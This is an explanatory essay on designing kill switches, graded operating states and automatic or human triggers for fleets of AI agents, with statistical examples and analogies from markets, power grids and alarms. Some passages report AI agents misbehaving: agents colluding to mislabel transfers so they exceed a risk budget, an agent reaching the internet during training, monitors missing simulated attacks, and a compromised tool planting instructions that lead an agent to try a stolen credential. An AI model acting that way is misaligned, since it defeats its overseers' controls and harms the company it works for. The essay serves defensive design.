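The simplest rule trips the brake when one measurement reaches a fixed limit. Suppose a separate program rechecks 1,000 completed payments every ten minutes and normally finds about 10 errors. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the limit is 20 errors, chance alone will trip the brake about once in 290 samples, or every two days. If a fault raises the average from 10 errors to 14, only about one sample in 13 will reach the limit, so the brake will take more than two hours on average to trip. A lower limit would detect the fault sooner but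 cause more false trips.

A fixed threshold ignores every earlier sample. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence from successive samples. The company first chooses the smallest rise worth detecting, here from 10 errors to 14. It then sets a reference value halfway between them, at 12. After each sample, the software adds the number of errors to a running score and subtracts 12. If the result is negative, it resets the score to zero. The brake trips when the score passes a limit, here 12:

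new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + errors − 12)

In this run, the fault begins just after 10:30.

| Time | Errors in 1,000 payments | Errors − 12 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 10:20 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 10:30 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 10:40 | 15 | +3 | 3 |
| 10:50 | 13 | +1 | 4 |
| 11:00 | 16 | +4 | 8 |
| 11:10 | 11 | −1 | 7 |
| 11:20 | 17 | +5 | 12 |
| 11:30 | 14 | +2 | 14, trip |

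No count comes near 20, but the brake trips within an hour of the fault. If the counts vary only by chance, this test takes about seven samples on average to detect the rise, compared with 13 for the fixed line. It also trips falsely less often, in fewer than one sample in 400. The reset keeps a long run of good samples from offsetting later bad ones and hiding a fault.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as the same trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used CUSUM on real agent runs. His monitor compared each step with a prediction learned from healthy runs and added up the differences. On an outside benchmark, it caught about half of the failures that still had at least nine steps to run, but none of those that ended within three steps,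 which made up 61% of all failures. CUSUM is useful against slow drift, but a company still needs a fixed threshold for sudden jumps.

The test also depends on having the correct normal value. When Dubey tuned the monitor to one model and used it on another, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. The brake therefore needs retuning whenever a company replaces the model its agents run on.

### Why most trips may be false

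Even an accurate detector produces mostly false trips if emergencies are rare. Suppose an emergency occurs in one hour of every 10,000, and the detector trips in 95% of emergency hours and 0.1% of normal hours. Over a million hours, it would catch 95 of 100 emergencies but also trip falsely about 1,000 times, so only about 9% of its trips would be real. A company running agents day and night would have an emergency about every 14 months and a false trip about every six weeks.

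Catching all 100 emergencies would raise the share of trips that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting false trips to 0.01% of normal hours would raise it to about half. For the same reason, a single tripwire, such as a fake credential, can be enough. If it caught only 30% of emergencies but tripped falsely once in a million hours, about 97% of its trips would be real.

A false-trip rate of 0.1% is optimistic for agent monitors today. Dubey's monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. At those rates, if one run in 10,000 failed, the monitor would raise more than 3,000 false alarms for each real one. A simpler program, which recalculated each agent's stated total from the tool results the agent had received, caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Those are too few runs to establish a rate of 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 healthy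 runs without a false alarm.

### Two votes out of three

A common way to cut false trips is to install three detectors and trip the brake only when at least two go off. If each goes off falsely in 0.1% of normal hours, and their errors are independent, at least two will do so together in about three normal hours per million. If each catches 95% of emergencies, at least two will catch 99.3% of them. About 97% of trips would then be real.

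Majority voting improves detection only when the individual monitors are good. Three independent monitors with Dubey's error rates would flag 7.7% of healthy runs by majority vote, instead of 17%, but would catch 56% of failures, barely more than one monitor alone. If each monitor caught less than half of failures, voting would catch even fewer than a single monitor.

The assumption that the detectors trip falsely independently of one another is the weaker one. Suppose a tenth of each detector's false trips come from a data feed that all three use. The system's false trips then rise from three to about 102 per million hours, and only half of all trips are responses to real emergencies. Voting among three copies of one model works poorly for the same reason, since the copies can trip falsely together, and they may also miss the same emergency.

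A majority vote among detectors that work differently can suppress the only correct one. Dubey compared his monitor with a language model that judged the agents' work. The judge caught every case where an agent drifted from its goal. When damaged information had reached an agent, the monitor caught every case but the judge caught only 18%, so two such judges would usually outvote the monitor. Voting therefore suits three separate measurements of one quantity, such as the total paid according to the bank, the ledger and the payment software. Where detectors look for different dangers, each should be able to trigger at least a mild response on its own.

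A company must also decide how to count a detector that has stopped reporting. If it counts as a vote to trip, a false signal from one other detector halts the fleet. If it counts as a vote to continue, the fleet halts only when both remaining detectors vote to trip.

### How severe the first response should be

If only 9% of trips are real, there are about ten needless stops for each real emergency. Braking is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent in a real emergency is more than about ten times the cost of a needless stop. If halting the payments fleet for the hour it takes to investigate costs $20,000 in late fees and staff time, the halt is worthwhile when a real emergency would cost more than about $210,000 in that hour. The fleet can pay out up to $6 million a minute, so stopping payments easily meets this test. Stopping the agents from reading and matching invoices probably doesn't,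 unless they are leaking data.

The first response should therefore stop the actions that could do fast or irreversible harm and leave the rest running while someone checks the alarm. A second, independent signal can justify moving to a stricter response. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a similar range of responses, from limiting the fastest agents to pausing all non-essential activity.

Besides wasting hours, false trips can make people less responsive to real emergencies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes one accident scenario in which people who have seen many harmless alarms gradually stop responding to real ones, and another in which a mistaken stop makes people less willing to order or obey the next. A mild first response reduces this damage, but it's the wrong choice for an alert that is rarely false and signals harm that could spread within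 minutes, such as an agent using stolen administrator credentials. In that case the brake should stop everything before anyone investigates.

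## Operating states that limit what agents may do

A company that wants a mild response to a first alarm and a harsher one to a second has to decide in advance how many operating states there are, what agents may still do in each, and what moves the fleet between them. Engineers call this kind of system a state machine, meaning that it is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states and can make only permitted changes between them.

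*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, has a state machine for each agent's session. A session waits, then runs, and can switch between running and paused until it ends as stopped, completed or failed. The software prevents a session from leaving those final states, so a stopped session cannot resume. A fleet's operating states work the same way, except that one state applies to every agent and each state permits different actions.

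The central rule is that an action runs only if the per-action check allows it and the current level permits its kind. If P(L) is the set of kinds of action that level L permits:

action a runs at level L only if check(a) = allow and kind(a) is in P(L)

A payment must pass both tests. The level can block a payment that passes the check, as the halt did with the stationery supplier's invoice, and the check blocks a payment to an unknown account even on a normal day. The enforcement point has to read the level at every call. If it read the level only at the start of a task, an agent would keep permissions that the company withdrew partway through.

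The rule also requires someone to sort actions into kinds. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* uses four for agents that manage servers: observing, proposing a change, making a change, and deleting. Agents can observe and propose anywhere. They can make changes without approval on a development system, but on the live system they need approval for each change and can't delete anything. These limits depend on where the agent is working, but a company could use the same four kinds of action for operating states by making the limits depend on the condition of the fleet.

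It should be easier to move an agent to a stricter level than to move it back. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a system that grades an agent separately for each skill. The software lowers the agent's level automatically when the quality of its work falls, but raising the level requires evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person.

### Why each level should permit less than the last

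Anything that a stricter level permits, every milder level should permit too. With level 1 as the mildest of five:

P(1) ⊇ P(2) ⊇ P(3) ⊇ P(4) ⊇ P(5)

Each stricter state should permit only actions that the less strict states also permit. Otherwise an alarm could give agents a power they didn't have before, and an attacker could unlock that power by setting off a false alarm. This ordering also determines what happens when monitors trigger different states. If one triggers lower payment limits and another triggers read-only access, the software applies read-only access, which permits nothing that the payment limits forbid.

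A designer can break this rule by accident. Suppose the software refuses all payments above $1,000 at level 2 but lets agents pay up to $5,000 at level 3 if a person approves. A $4,000 invoice blocked at level 2 could then be paid at level 3, when conditions are worse. To prevent this, level 2 should also send larger invoices to a person instead of refusing them.

Emergency actions are harder to accommodate. After a halt, the company may want to recall payments that its bank hasn't completed. If agents could recall payments only during a halt, the halt would give them a new power instead of only limiting them. The company can permit recalls at the milder levels as well, or leave them to staff and to a separate program outside the fleet. At full stop, only staff and the separate program can recall payments, because the agents can't act.

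### Five levels for the payments fleet

The design below uses the program that rechecks 1,000 completed payments every ten minutes and normally finds about 10 errors. The thresholds are illustrative and, for simplicity, are fixed limits on a single sample. A company could add a cumulative sum to catch slow drift.

| Level | What agents may do | The fleet enters when | The fleet returns to the next milder level when |
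|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal | Read, match and draft; pay up to $5,000 alone, and more with a person's approval | Level 2 ends | This is the mildest level |
| 2. Lower limits | Read, match and draft; pay up to $1,000 alone, and more with a person's approval | A sample contains 20 or more errors | Three samples in a row contain 14 or fewer errors |
| 3. Approval | Read, match and draft; pay only with a person's approval | A sample contains 30 or more errors | Three samples in a row contain 19 or fewer errors, and the duty manager agrees |
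| 4. Read-only | Read and match | A data source fails a test with a known answer, or a monitor misses three heartbeats | All tests pass for 30 minutes, and the duty manager agrees |
| 5. Full stop | Nothing | An agent uses a planted credential, or an authorised person orders a stop | Investigators have found the cause, and a senior manager releases the stop |

The fleet can move directly to any stricter level, but it returns toward normal operation one level at a time and stays at least 30 minutes at each level from 2 to 5. Only level 2 ends without a person's decision, because a mistaken return from it does the least harm.

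Each level addresses a different danger. Reviewers can catch many ordinary errors, so a rise in errors leads to more review. If a data source has failed, payments have to stop, because the reviewer sees the same false account number as the agent and approval gives little protection. An agent that tries a planted credential may be searching for secrets, so even letting it read data is dangerous.

Each approval must also cover only one payment. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes approvals that expire and apply only to the exact tool and inputs approved, so an agent can't use approval for a $300 invoice to pay a different one for $3,000.

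Level 3 restricts the fleet more than it appears to. A fleet that makes 1,000 payments every ten minutes makes 6,000 an hour. Suppose nine in ten are for $1,000 or less, and ten reviewers each spend a minute on a payment. They can review 600 an hour, just enough to cover the payments over $1,000 that need review at level 2. At level 3 every payment needs review, so the backlog grows by 5,400 an hour. Reviewers may then start to approve payments without checking them, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. The company would do better to give reviewers the urgent payments and let the rest wait.

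### One bad afternoon

Suppose a sample at 13:20 contains 22 errors. The software moves the fleet to level 2, although nobody knows the cause yet. The next sample contains 18, which is too many for a return to normal. At 13:40 the count reaches 31 and the fleet enters level 3. During the 20 minutes at level 2, agents can pay about 1,800 invoices without human involvement, but no single mistake can cost more than $1,000.

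At 13:52 a reviewer notices that two unrelated suppliers have the same bank account. She rejects both payments, but she may already have approved others with false account numbers. Three minutes later, a routine test of the lookup tool returns the wrong account for a dummy supplier. The fleet drops to read-only, so agents cannot start any more payments.

An attacker has taken over the tool and hidden instructions in its replies. At 14:10 one copy follows them and tries a planted credential, which it can do because level 4 still lets agents read. The software stops all 200 copies, including the 199 that never touched the credential.

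By 15:40 engineers have replaced the tool and changed the exposed passwords, and a senior manager releases the fleet to level 4. The tests pass for half an hour, so at 16:10 the duty manager allows level 3. The program now checks the agents' proposals before reviewers correct them, because checking them afterward would measure the reviewers' work. The next five samples contain 12, 21, 11, 9 and 13 errors. The second sample has 21 because some drafts still held account numbers from the bad tool. The fleet has to wait for three good samples after that one, and reaches level 2 at 17:00.

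The samples at level 2 contain 10, 15, 9, 12 and 11 errors. The 15 is probably due to chance, but it delays the return to normal from 17:30 to 17:50. Over the afternoon, the company restricts its agents for four and a half hours and allows no payments for two and a quarter of those hours.

With only an on-off switch, the company would have had to choose at 13:20 between a halt and leaving the $5,000 limit in place for another 35 minutes while it waited for better evidence. The halt might well have been needless, since chance alone produces such a sample about every two days.

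### Returning to a milder level

The fleet enters level 2 at 20 errors but can't leave it until samples contain 14 or fewer. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. A thermostat does the same when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every minute.

Without the gap between thresholds, the fleet would keep switching between levels. Suppose a fault raises the average to 20 errors, and the company uses 20 as the threshold in both directions. About 53% of samples would reach the threshold, so the fleet would change level about three times an hour. It would spend almost half its time at the normal limits despite the fault. Each return to those limits would also release larger payments that were waiting.

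With the lower exit threshold, only about one sample in ten would qualify, and three random samples would all qualify less than once in 800 tries. After a real repair, when the average is back at 10, three samples in a row qualify 77% of the time. The gap therefore prevents most mistaken returns and usually adds little delay.

A minimum stay at each level protects against a different error. A restriction can change the measurement that triggered it. At read-only, agents make no payments, so payment errors fall to zero whether or not anyone has repaired the fault. If the fleet could leave read-only on the basis of that count alone, it would return to work, fail and be restricted again. A minimum stay slows this cycle and gives people time to investigate, but it can't end it, so the fleet leaves level 4 only after tests of the data sources and monitors themselves.

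The minimum stay must never delay a move to a stricter level. The share-trading program with the 3% daily loss limit breaks this rule. According to *Risk Management Module*, part of its documentation, nobody can activate the kill switch again for 60 minutes after someone releases it. The developer wanted to prevent rapid switching on and off, but an incompletely repaired fault is likely to return in that first hour. The program's automatic breakers can still reject orders during that time, but a person can't use the kill switch if they see a danger that the breakers don't measure.

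Those breakers reset after an hour once conditions are normal, and the documentation lists no reset threshold milder than the one that trips them. A portfolio hovering around the 10% loss limit could therefore stop and restart repeatedly.

### DEFCON and the electricity grid

The best-known graded alert system is DEFCON ("defense readiness condition"), which the US armed forces use. Its five levels run from DEFCON 5, normal peacetime readiness, to DEFCON 1, maximum readiness for when nuclear war is imminent or under way. Different forces can be at different levels. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most US forces went to DEFCON 3, while Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, went to DEFCON 2.

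DEFCON is like an operating state in that a single order changes the condition of many units at once. But a more severe DEFCON level prepares forces to do more and act sooner, whereas a stricter operating state takes authority away from agents. The numbering also runs in the opposite direction. In the payments table, level 5 is a full stop, so someone used to DEFCON who orders "level one" in an emergency would restore normal operation. Naming the state in the order, such as "read-only", avoids this problem.

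The alert levels used on North America's electricity grid are a closer match. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets the grid's reliability standards, defines three levels of energy emergency alert. At level 1, a grid operator has committed all its available generation and may struggle to keep enough in reserve. At level 2, it can't meet expected demand and starts to reduce demand, for instance by appealing to the public or cutting off customers who have agreed to interruptions. At level 3, it is cutting off ordinary customers or is about to.

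These alerts depend on the balance of supply and demand across the whole system, so a household can lose power even if it uses very little. Coordinators can declare any level without first declaring the milder ones. They can also be slow to lift an alert. In the winter storm of February 2021, the Texas grid operator stayed in its emergency state for more than a day after it stopped ordering blackouts.

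Cutting demand helps to restore a power grid's balance, so the comparison with agents is imperfect. Restricting agents limits the damage they can do, but someone still has to find and repair the cause.

### Levels in existing agent systems

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, finds that papers mention kill switches and similar limits in passing, but that these are "rarely specified at reproducible detail". One would expect to find graded operating states in this field, since trading software can lose money in seconds.

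Developers' own pages describe more examples, though none reports a test. The share-trading program has four modes: simulated trading, human approval for each order, autonomy within bounds, and full autonomy. An order has to pass the kill switch, the breakers, the trading limits and the current mode. The mode is set in a configuration file, and the breakers don't change it. The program only sends warnings when the account falls 5% or 8% below its peak, then activates the kill switch at 10%, with no automatic response in between.

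A software project also named Agentic Trading has something like a middle level. When the day's loss reaches a limit, its engine bars the agent from opening new positions. The software also adds a notice of the restriction to the model's input, so the model can plan around it instead of proposing trades the engine will reject.

SkillsMP, a directory of instruction files for AI agents, lists a file that describes a tiered kill switch for a trading agent. At tier 4, the agent tries to sell all its positions, retrying up to five times with growing pauses, cancels its open orders, and halts until a person restarts it. If the file is only a set of instructions to the agent, the kill switch works only if the agent follows them.

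*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes software that sits between a trading agent and the exchange, outside the agent's control. The software maintains a "trust state" based on signs such as prompt injection alerts, and lowers the agent's exposure limits as trust declines. This is more flexible than five fixed levels, but staff may find it harder to know exactly what an agent can still do in an emergency.

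*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed set of levels, though it applies them to single agents. It points out that halting a trading agent mid-trade can leave it with a position unprotected against price changes. At the first level, the agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person approves its riskiest decisions. At the second, it can finish its current task but not set new goals. At the third, it loses some tools or gets read-only versions of them. At the fourth, it works in a simulation where its tool calls return realistic results but change nothing. Unless the third level also bars new goals, an agent moved there from the second could set them again.

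Wang and colleagues tested their framework on 1,033 scenarios that a language model wrote. The framework detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only 58% of attempts while they were happening. The researchers compared it with two other monitoring systems but not with a plain stop, so the result can't show whether four levels are better than one.

Commercial products mostly let operators choose how widely a stop applies. MuleSoft, which makes one such product, argues that the right response to an incident is "rarely all or nothing". PolicyLayer's *The Kill Switch* can pause one agent, a group of agents that share a policy, or all of an organisation's agents. Paused agents can still check balances, fetch market data and queue transactions, so the pause is in effect a read-only level. PolicyLayer claims its product would cut a 38-minute response to under a minute, but its example is an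 invented incident.

*The Irreversibility Budget* comes closest to an experiment. In its design, controls tighten as the shared risk budget runs down, until the software freezes all outside actions. Over 300 simulated runs of the fifty-agent fleet, per-action limits alone let exposure reach an average of 2.4 times the fleet-wide limit. A breaker that halted the fleet once losses reached the fleet-wide limit kept exposure to 1.03 times that limit if losses were recorded immediately. When losses were recorded 50 steps late in a 1,000-step simulation, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit, almost as high as with per-action limits alone. The simulation didn't compare several levels with a single stop, but its results suggest that strict levels need entry conditions based on signs of danger that appear before losses are recorded.

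### What levels cost

Every extra level needs thresholds, tests and staff who remember what it permits. Going from five levels to ten raises the number of possible moves to a stricter level from ten to 45, and the number of single-step returns from four to nine. If a company can't explain in one sentence what a level prevents, it should probably merge that level with the next one.

Some actions fit no category. An email asking a supplier to confirm its bank details changes nothing in the company's records, so it could count as reading, but it could also carry confidential data out of the company. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, which sorts actions by how reversible and how damaging they are, notes that broad categories block safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

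*The Irreversibility Budget* counts an unfamiliar action against the budget at the highest rate of any class it could belong to. Operating states can apply an equivalent rule by permitting unlabelled actions only at level 1. Agents must not label their own actions, because when agents in the simulation colluded to label final transfers as refundable, the fleet exceeded its limit in 77% of runs.

An enforcement point may also be using an outdated level. If it checks the level only every 30 seconds, the payments fleet could take hundreds of actions under the old one. ClawForge's *Kill switches for AI assistants* describes a product that stores the stop as a central state instead of sending a command to each machine, and argues that software should default to the safe setting when it loses contact. The drawback is that a network fault can trigger this default, just as it can trip a dead-man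 switch.

Operators may also leave the fleet at a middle level, such as level 3, for too long, because it feels responsible and nobody wants to restore full authority just before another incident. Meanwhile, thousands of invoices go unpaid, or reviewers approve them without reading them. A deadline can help if a manager must then either lift the restriction or record a reason for keeping it. The restriction shouldn't expire automatically, because the danger may still be there.

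A middle level can also tempt people to choose a restriction that doesn't address the problem. A manager who sees signs of stolen credentials and has only a kill switch must either stop the agents or let them continue. If the system has five levels, the manager can instead lower payment limits, which does nothing about the stolen credentials.

### Steering one action instead of stopping the fleet

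Some security companies argue that most incidents don't call for a stop. Check Point made this case in November 2026, according to the Finnish trade publication ETN. It says that an agent hijacked by an attacker must stop at once, but it considers agents that pursue their own tasks too persistently far more common. When such an agent meets an obstacle, it tries to use a tool or file that it shouldn't. Shutting it down also ends useful work, such as a half-finished software migration, and Check Point warns that users will look for ways around controls that interrupt them too often.

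Another way to limit an agent is to steer it, using software that compares each proposed action with the agent's original task, blocks dangerous actions and tries to offer a safe way to continue. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) describes a similar product, whose maker claims that refusing an action without offering an alternative can push an agent towards riskier attempts.

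In Check Point's own early laboratory tests, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without protection. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the AgentDyn benchmark, agents with steering completed more tasks than undefended agents, and no attack succeeded. Steering is probably better than a stop for a single agent that has gone slightly off course.

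Steering still checks one action at a time, so it can miss the same system-wide dangers. In the purchasing simulation, every order was a reasonable response to a supplier's price rise, so steering that judged each order against the agent's task would have had nothing to correct. As the fleet grew to 1,000 agents, its exposure under per-action limits reached 48 times the permitted total. At the payments company, steering might prompt an agent to look up a doubtful account number again, but the compromised tool would return the same false answer.

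ETN cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of overeager agents, but those agents were also using a shared message board. Correcting one agent's next action would have left the board in place and the other agents running. Shared instructions can also spread quickly. *The Irreversibility Budget* examined recorded runs from a public benchmark in which agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action.

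A company can steer individual agents day to day and still lower the operating state when the whole fleet is at risk. The operating state can itself guide agents, as when the software tells a trading agent that it can't open new positions. Check Point also wants to keep the kill switch for hijacked agents, and to make it automatic because it believes people can't react fast enough.

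## Automatic and human triggers

Check Point wants brakes to trip automatically. Whether they should depends partly on how much money a company loses when a human reacts slowly. An automatic brake that stops the fleet for no reason also costs money, and the company can estimate and compare the two costs.

### The cost of delay and the cost of false trips

Suppose a fleet has N real emergencies a year, and each does h dollars of harm a minute until the brake takes effect. If the brake takes effect d minutes after the alarm, the delay costs N × h × d a year. An automatic brake has a much shorter delay but also trips falsely F times a year, at a cost of c each time:

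yearly cost with a human trigger = N × h × d(human)

yearly cost with an automatic trigger = N × h × d(automatic) + F × c

Suppose the payments company has two emergencies a year, each doing $20,000 of harm a minute. If a person takes 30 minutes to stop the fleet, the delay costs 2 × $20,000 × 30, or $1.2 million a year. If software stops it in 10 seconds, the delay costs about $6,700. The automatic trigger therefore saves about $1,193,000 a year before counting false trips. If each false trip costs $50,000, including the halt and the slow return through the milder levels, the automatic trigger is cheaper with up to 23 false trips a year.

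The detector in the earlier base-rate example tripped falsely about ten times for each real emergency. At that rate, the automatic brake here would trip falsely about 21 times a year and would cost about $1,057,000, only 12% less than the human one.

The result depends heavily on how quickly people respond. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during evaluations of OpenAI's models in July 2026, stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour. On 20 September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours after an alert to end a training run in which an agent had reached the internet, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The table applies such delays to the payments fleet.

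| Human delay | Yearly cost of the delay | Most false trips a year at which the automatic brake is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $200,000 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | $1.2 million | 23 |
| 1 hour | $2.4 million | 47 |
| 2.5 hours | $6 million | 119 |

The formula assumes that harm continues at a steady rate. If the harm starts at $20,000 a minute and doubles every ten minutes, a half-hour delay costs about $2 million per emergency instead of $600,000. If all the harm happens in the first five seconds, neither trigger prevents it, and only a check before the agent acts could.

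It also assumes that the monitor detects every emergency. When the monitor misses one, the software doesn't act and nobody gets paged, so the emergency costs the same with either trigger. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring, described in a risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of them every time. If the payments company's monitor missed half of its emergencies, the automatic brake would be cheaper only if it had 11 or fewer false trips a year.

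Rare disasters can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose that once in a century an emergency does $1 billion of harm in half an hour. The expected loss from a human delay would be $10 million a year, enough to justify nearly 200 false trips a year. But no company can tell from its own records whether such an event happens once in a century or once in a thousand years, and that difference changes the expected loss tenfold.

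### When stopping does the harm

The comparison can reverse when a halt is dangerous. Suppose the agents dispatch ambulances instead of paying invoices. During a halt, callers wait until human dispatchers take over, and some patients may die. If the expected harm of one needless halt is equivalent to $1.5 million and the other figures stay the same, one false trip a year raises the cost of the automatic brake to about $1,507,000, compared with $1.2 million for the human one. The automatic brake is cheaper only if it trips falsely fewer than about four times in five years.

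An abrupt stop can also add to the harm in a real emergency. A person might hand the waiting calls to dispatchers before stopping the agents, while software that acts in ten seconds leaves those callers with nobody to help them. The faster stop saves about $597,000 per emergency in this example. If its abruptness does more harm than that, the automatic brake is worse even if it never trips falsely.

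One fleet may need both automatic and human triggers, because some of its actions are safer to stop than others. Software could block the ambulance agents from changing hospital records as soon as an alarm sounds, because a late update does little damage. A person could still decide whether to stop sending ambulances.

### Trading halts on stock markets

Stock exchanges have much more experience than AI companies with automatic halts that apply to everyone. US regulators introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6% in a day. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the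 market until the next trading day.

The thresholds used to be falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour, and the market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and replaced the Dow with the S&P 500.

The new version first halted trading in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The index fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, three times within minutes of the opening, but the fall never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market firms studied the four halts and concluded in 2021 that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group was assessing its own industry's safeguard, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered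 the halt.

China had a much worse experience. Its stock-market circuit breaker, which began operating on 4 January 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index fell 5% on the first afternoon and reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7% about two minutes after the halt ended. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

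Only two percentage points separated the halt from the closure, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed, before the market closed. China's securities regulator blamed this kind of rush when it withdrew the rule. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices rose on the first day without the breaker but fell further later in the month, so the breaker can't explain the whole decline.

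### Rushing to trade before a halt

Economists call the rush towards a known threshold the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994 with a model of traders who can buy or sell now or later. When the price is close to the threshold, waiting becomes risky because trading may halt first, so traders place their orders sooner. Their orders move the price and make the halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), which models investors who disagree about a share's prospects. In their model, a circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the threshold.

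Evidence for the magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied five-minute price changes on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where no share could rise or fall more than 7% in a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster as they approached the lower limit, which is more relevant to a crash. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain. Reaching a limit there triggered a short auction before normal trading resumed, so a trader who waited lost only a few minutes.

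A laboratory experiment suggests that this difference matters. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) ran nine small markets in which participants traded an asset under one of three rules: after a large price move, trading continued, paused temporarily, or ended for the period. Participants brought trades forward when the market might close completely. The rule made no difference to how far prices strayed from the asset's true value, although the theory predicts that early trades push prices off course.

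The experiment included only a few markets, and the studies of Taiwan and Spain concern limits on individual shares. Together they suggest that a short pause with a known end causes less of a rush than a long closure, and that a company should leave a wide gap between its first threshold and a full stop.

The agents in one company's fleet don't compete to sell the same shares, so this danger is smaller for them. It could still arise if each agent has a target to meet and can see how close the fleet is to its spending limit. An agent with thirty invoices to finish might submit them all at once, before it is stopped. The company can remove this incentive by showing its staff, but not the agents, how much the fleet has left to spend.

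### How people fail

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and timed their responses to alarms from patient monitors. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when there had been more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The study can't completely separate fatigue from workload, since a nurse with many alarms may also be busier. A duty manager who receives several false alerts in one shift is in a similar position, so the delay d in the formula may grow with the number of false alarms.

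People are also reluctant to give up on something they started. In an experiment published in 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive deciding how much of a further $20 million to give a company division. Some had earlier chosen that division over another to receive research money, while others were told that a previous executive had chosen it. When the division had done badly since then, students who had chosen it gave it about $13.1 million on average, compared with $9.4 million from those who hadn't. The students weren't running a real business, but the result is a reason not to leave the decision to stop a fleet of agents solely to the team that launched it.

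Unclear authority can delay a stop even when someone has noticed the danger. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. The July outage came more than five weeks later, and the people who responded to it did not know about the board. OpenAI says some of these early signals should have led to a faster response, and it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. At Knight Capital, staff spent 45 minutes looking for the fault while the system kept trading.

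### How automatic brakes fail

In March 2008, an engineer at the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia installed a software update on an office computer. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the plant's control system. The safety system treated the missing data as a drop in the reactor's cooling water and shut the reactor down, although the water level was normal. The plant stayed offline for 48 hours. The safety system had acted as its designers intended, since missing data could have meant a real loss of water.

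An attacker can deliberately trigger an automatic stop. Polish trains stop when they receive a certain sequence of three radio tones. In August 2023 someone broadcast the tones near Szczecin and stopped about 20 trains, though nobody was hurt. The system didn't check who sent the signal, so a cheap transmitter was enough. A fleet that halts when an agent uses a planted credential could have the same weakness. An attacker who discovers the credential could halt all 200 copies by putting it in a supplier's invoice with hidden instructions to use it. Requiring two different signals for a full stop would make this attack harder but would also delay the response to an agent that is really stealing credentials.

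Some brakes fail in situations their designers never considered. US exchanges also have brakes for individual securities, which pause trading for five minutes after a sharp price move. On 24 August 2015 they tripped 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. With so many pauses, traders couldn't do this reliably, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The rules triggered each pause separately and didn't account for hundreds of pauses at once.

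OpenAI had a smaller failure of this kind in its own data centres. A protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computers to models. According to OpenAI, the automated systems that allocate computing capacity then interacted to cause delays and errors across several models for about 30 minutes. Stopping one automated system can disrupt others that depend on it, so a company has to test its stop mechanism while the other systems are running.

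### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rules of August 2026 combine an automatic alarm with a human decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the alarm. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which analyze the agent's reasoning, tool calls and order of actions. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

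The most severe alarms page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Responders can end the experiment at once, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they can't disprove the alarm within 30 minutes.

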